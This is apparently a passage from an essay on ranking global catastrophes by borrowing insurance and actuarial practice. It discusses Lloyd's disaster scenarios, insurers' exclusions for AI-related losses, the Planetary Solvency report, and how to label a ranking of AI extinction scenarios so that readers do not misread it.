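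Extinction is a special case, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. An insurer could sell extinction cover for a dollar and never lose money, so the price would not be evidence of how large the risk is. Rowe and Beard report a similar objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, to betting on extinction in prediction markets.

### Disaster scenarios at Lloyd's

Insurers still have to manage risks whose frequency they don't know. Lloyd's of London is a market in which businesses called syndicates insure large and unusual risks. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* describes events that Lloyd's uses to test each syndicate and the market as a whole. Every syndicate must estimate its losses from a fixed set of events, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. It must also choose two more events that could cause it large losses and that the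 other scenarios don't cover.

Choosing those two events is close to ranking risks by mechanism, because the underwriters have to identify which single event could trigger many of their policies at once, and they can do that without knowing how often it happens. The fixed set also changes. In January 2026 a market panel was working on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop", according to Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026).

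Lloyd's then limits how much a syndicate may lose in a scenario. Under its *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), the loss before reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) should not exceed 80% of the syndicate's combined capital and expected profit, and the loss after reinsurance should not exceed 30%. A syndicate with £500 million of capital and expected profit could therefore lose up to £400 million before reinsurance and £150 million after it. If its estimated loss exceeds either limit, it has to sell less cover or buy more reinsurance, whatever the chance of the event. Syndicates with their own risk models are exempt from these limits for the two events they choose themselves.

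Other rules deal with more extreme or less certain losses:

- For syndicates with their own models of insurance claims, the 1-in-500-year loss may not exceed 135% of the 1-in-200-year loss. The $1 billion policy would break this rule if its annual probability were 1 in 300, because the first of those losses would be $1 billion and the second zero. At 1 in 10,000 both would be zero and the policy would pass.
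- Each syndicate reports what would happen if losses from its most important natural hazard, other than US windstorms, were 25% higher than its model predicts.
- With some exceptions, a syndicate needs permission in advance to insure against war or against nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological risks.

Syndicates still need probabilities as well as scenarios, because a stress test can show whether they would survive a particular event but not how often to expect one. They also have to report their average and 1-in-200-year losses from catastrophes, including non-natural ones. These figures depend much more on judgement for wars and cyber-attacks than for hurricanes.

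### How insurers treated AI in 2026

In 2026, many existing insurance policies did not mention AI and might have covered AI losses by accident. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares this "silent AI" exposure with cyber risk. In 2019, Lloyd's required policies to state clearly whether they covered losses from cyber events.

Many insurers responded by narrowing their cover. beSpacific's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims tied to AI use. Hopkins (2026) discussed "absolute" exclusions in *AI and Policy Wordings*, an April presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association. The law firm Fenwick warned that insurers might also remove cover less visibly, by changing definitions and standard forms.

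Their main worry seems to be that many claims could arrive together. Regulation Tomorrow cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which pointed out that many businesses rely on the same few AI models. The insurer Chubb also says AI may make losses more correlated, partly because one error can repeat across many transactions.

When claims are likely to happen together, an insurer's extreme losses can be much larger even if its average loss stays the same. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies that each pay $10 million and each have a 1% annual chance of a claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, its 1-in-200-year loss is four claims, or $40 million. If a fault in one model would cause claims on all 100 policies, and claims can't happen any other way, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is $1 billion.

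A limit on each policy doesn't always solve this, because lawyers can disagree about what the limit applies to. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan point out that the losses from one systemic failure might count as one claim with a single limit, or as many separate claims. If 100 clients each lost $1 million and the policy had a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer might owe $5 million or, ignoring deductibles, $100 million.

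Some AI cover remains available. Araullo (2026), in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, describes specialist AI insurance from Armilla, backed by Swiss Re and others. For larger losses, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American policy institute CSIS, suggests that Congress prepare a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on paying for nuclear accidents. CSIS also wants to fill in the missing data on the frequency and size of AI losses, which it says all pricing requires.

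These are mostly disputes about lawsuits and business losses, not human extinction. An exclusion is also poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. An insurer may exclude an event because it is frequent, because nobody can estimate its frequency, or because it would bankrupt the insurer even if it is rare. Anyone who moves AI up a ranking because insurers stopped covering it would need to know which reason applied.

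### Actuaries rate the planet

British actuaries have published something much closer to a ranking of global catastrophes. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the UK's professional body, published *Planetary Solvency* with the University of Exeter in January 2025. One of its authors works for the Government Actuary's Department. *Planetary Solvency* treats the natural world somewhat like a pension fund, and counts it as solvent as long as it can keep providing what people depend on, such as food and water.

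Trust and colleagues rated the risks by likelihood and impact. The impact scale runs from "limited" through "severe", "decimation" and "catastrophic" to "extreme".

| Area | Impact at the time | Impact by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Severe | Catastrophic highly likely, extreme possible to likely |
| Nature | Approaching severe | Catastrophic at least likely, extreme possible |
| Society | Limited to severe | Severe to decimation, possible to likely |
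| Economy | Limited | Decimation or catastrophic possible |

The report calls its ratings illustrative. They are based on published work and the writers' own judgement, with no new scientific research. The chart leaves out deaths because too little research existed on how many people the combined risks might kill. The report's disclaimer says that it does not provide actuarial advice.

Trust and colleagues have a good argument for using judgement. Some economic models predict small losses from climate change because they leave out whatever is hard to quantify. One widely used estimate, a 2% loss of world output at 3°C of warming, assumes that sectors making up 87% of the economy would hardly be affected. Other estimates for the same warming reach 44% or more. A precise figure that omits most of the danger could easily be worse than a rough rating that includes it.

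But their method suits stress tests better than comparisons. They recommend starting with the highest estimate of economic loss and reducing it only when evidence shows that it is too high. A company that wants to stay solvent has reason to be this cautious, but in a ranking, the same caution distorts the order unless it is applied to every entry. Suppose another catastrophe would cost 10% of world output. Climate change ranks above it if its estimated loss is 44% and below it if the estimate is 2%, so an author who used the highest estimate for one and a middle estimate for the other would determine the order by that choice.

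They also describe reverse stress testing, in which actuaries start with a failure, such as an insurer's bankruptcy, and look for events that could cause it. This is a good way to find pathways that nobody has listed, but it can't establish that the failure is likely, because it assumes the failure at the start. Trust and colleagues quote an earlier study based on this technique, but its forecast that readers should "expect" the loss of half the world's output between 2070 and 2090 needs separate evidence.

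The comparison with insurance standards also mixes time periods. Trust and colleagues contrast the 0.5% chance of failure allowed for an insurer with the 50% chance that common carbon budgets will miss their temperature target, but the first figure covers one year and the second covers the whole effort to limit warming. An insurer with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has about a 31% chance of failing at some point in 75 years, so the gap is far smaller than a factor of 100. A planet arguably still deserves a stricter standard than an insurance company.

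According to Trust and colleagues, nuclear facilities have to cope with hazards on a 1-in-10,000 basis. Safety standards of this kind require a probability or a bound. Ranking ten reactor designs by safety would not show which ones meet the standard, because all ten might pass or all ten might fail.

### What to publish with the order

In the actuaries' table, "catastrophic" for the climate means warming of more than 2°C by 2050. Trust and colleagues explain that this would not necessarily bring an immediate catastrophe for the economy or human life. But people often share charts without the explanation, and the word could easily mislead someone who saw only the table.

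The most important explanations should therefore be next to the ranking itself. Rowe and Beard recommend stating the purpose of any estimate and how confident its authors are. For a ranking of catastrophes, the notes might look like this:

| What to state | Invented example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For choosing research topics | Using the order to set prices |
| Criterion | Ranked by likelihood | Assuming the first entry does the most harm |
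| Severity threshold | At least 10 million deaths | Assuming every entry means extinction |
| Period | Starting between 2027 and 2056 | Reading a thirty-year risk as an annual one |
| Date | Evidence up to 1 December 2026 | Treating old AI tests as current |
| Tiers | Alphabetical order within each tier | Assuming the second entry is likelier than the third |
| Strength of evidence | Weak, no trials with 2026 models | Taking a lack of tests for a sign of safety |
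| Dissent | One scorer in five put this a tier higher, for reasons given below | Assuming everyone agreed |

The notes should also list the countermeasures the authors assumed. Rowe and Beard note that a high estimate can lead people to work harder on prevention, which makes the catastrophe less likely. If an entry ranks lower in the next edition, readers should be able to tell whether the earlier ranking was wrong or prevention succeeded.

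Adding a range of probabilities is useful, but people can also misinterpret the range. Rowe and Beard cite a study that gave a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They warn that policymakers and journalists often reduce such a range to its middle or one end, or conclude that a risk so poorly understood can be ignored. At 7% a year, the chance of war within ten years would be about 52%, which is a strong reason to pay attention. An author could print this ten-year figure beside the range.

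Walsh's list shows how easily a ranking's meaning can change when others describe it. Free Press Journal's article says that Walsh examined the most commonly cited scenarios and ranked them from least to most plausible, but its web address contains the words "five most likely scenarios". People may cite a scenario often because it makes a good story, so the five most cited need not be the five most likely. "Most likely" also suggests that the scenarios are likely, when all five could have tiny probabilities.

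The numbering adds to the confusion because number 1 is the scenario Walsh considers least plausible, while most readers expect it to be the top of a ranking. The severity threshold is also unclear. The list is about how AI might kill everyone, but Walsh estimates that the remaining nuclear weapons could kill roughly half of humanity. Nuclear war is fourth, making it the second most plausible of the five scenarios, but by that estimate it would not cause extinction by itself.

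Authors can't control every headline, but they can supply one short enough to use. For this list, it might be "Five often-discussed AI disasters, ranked by one expert from least to most plausible".
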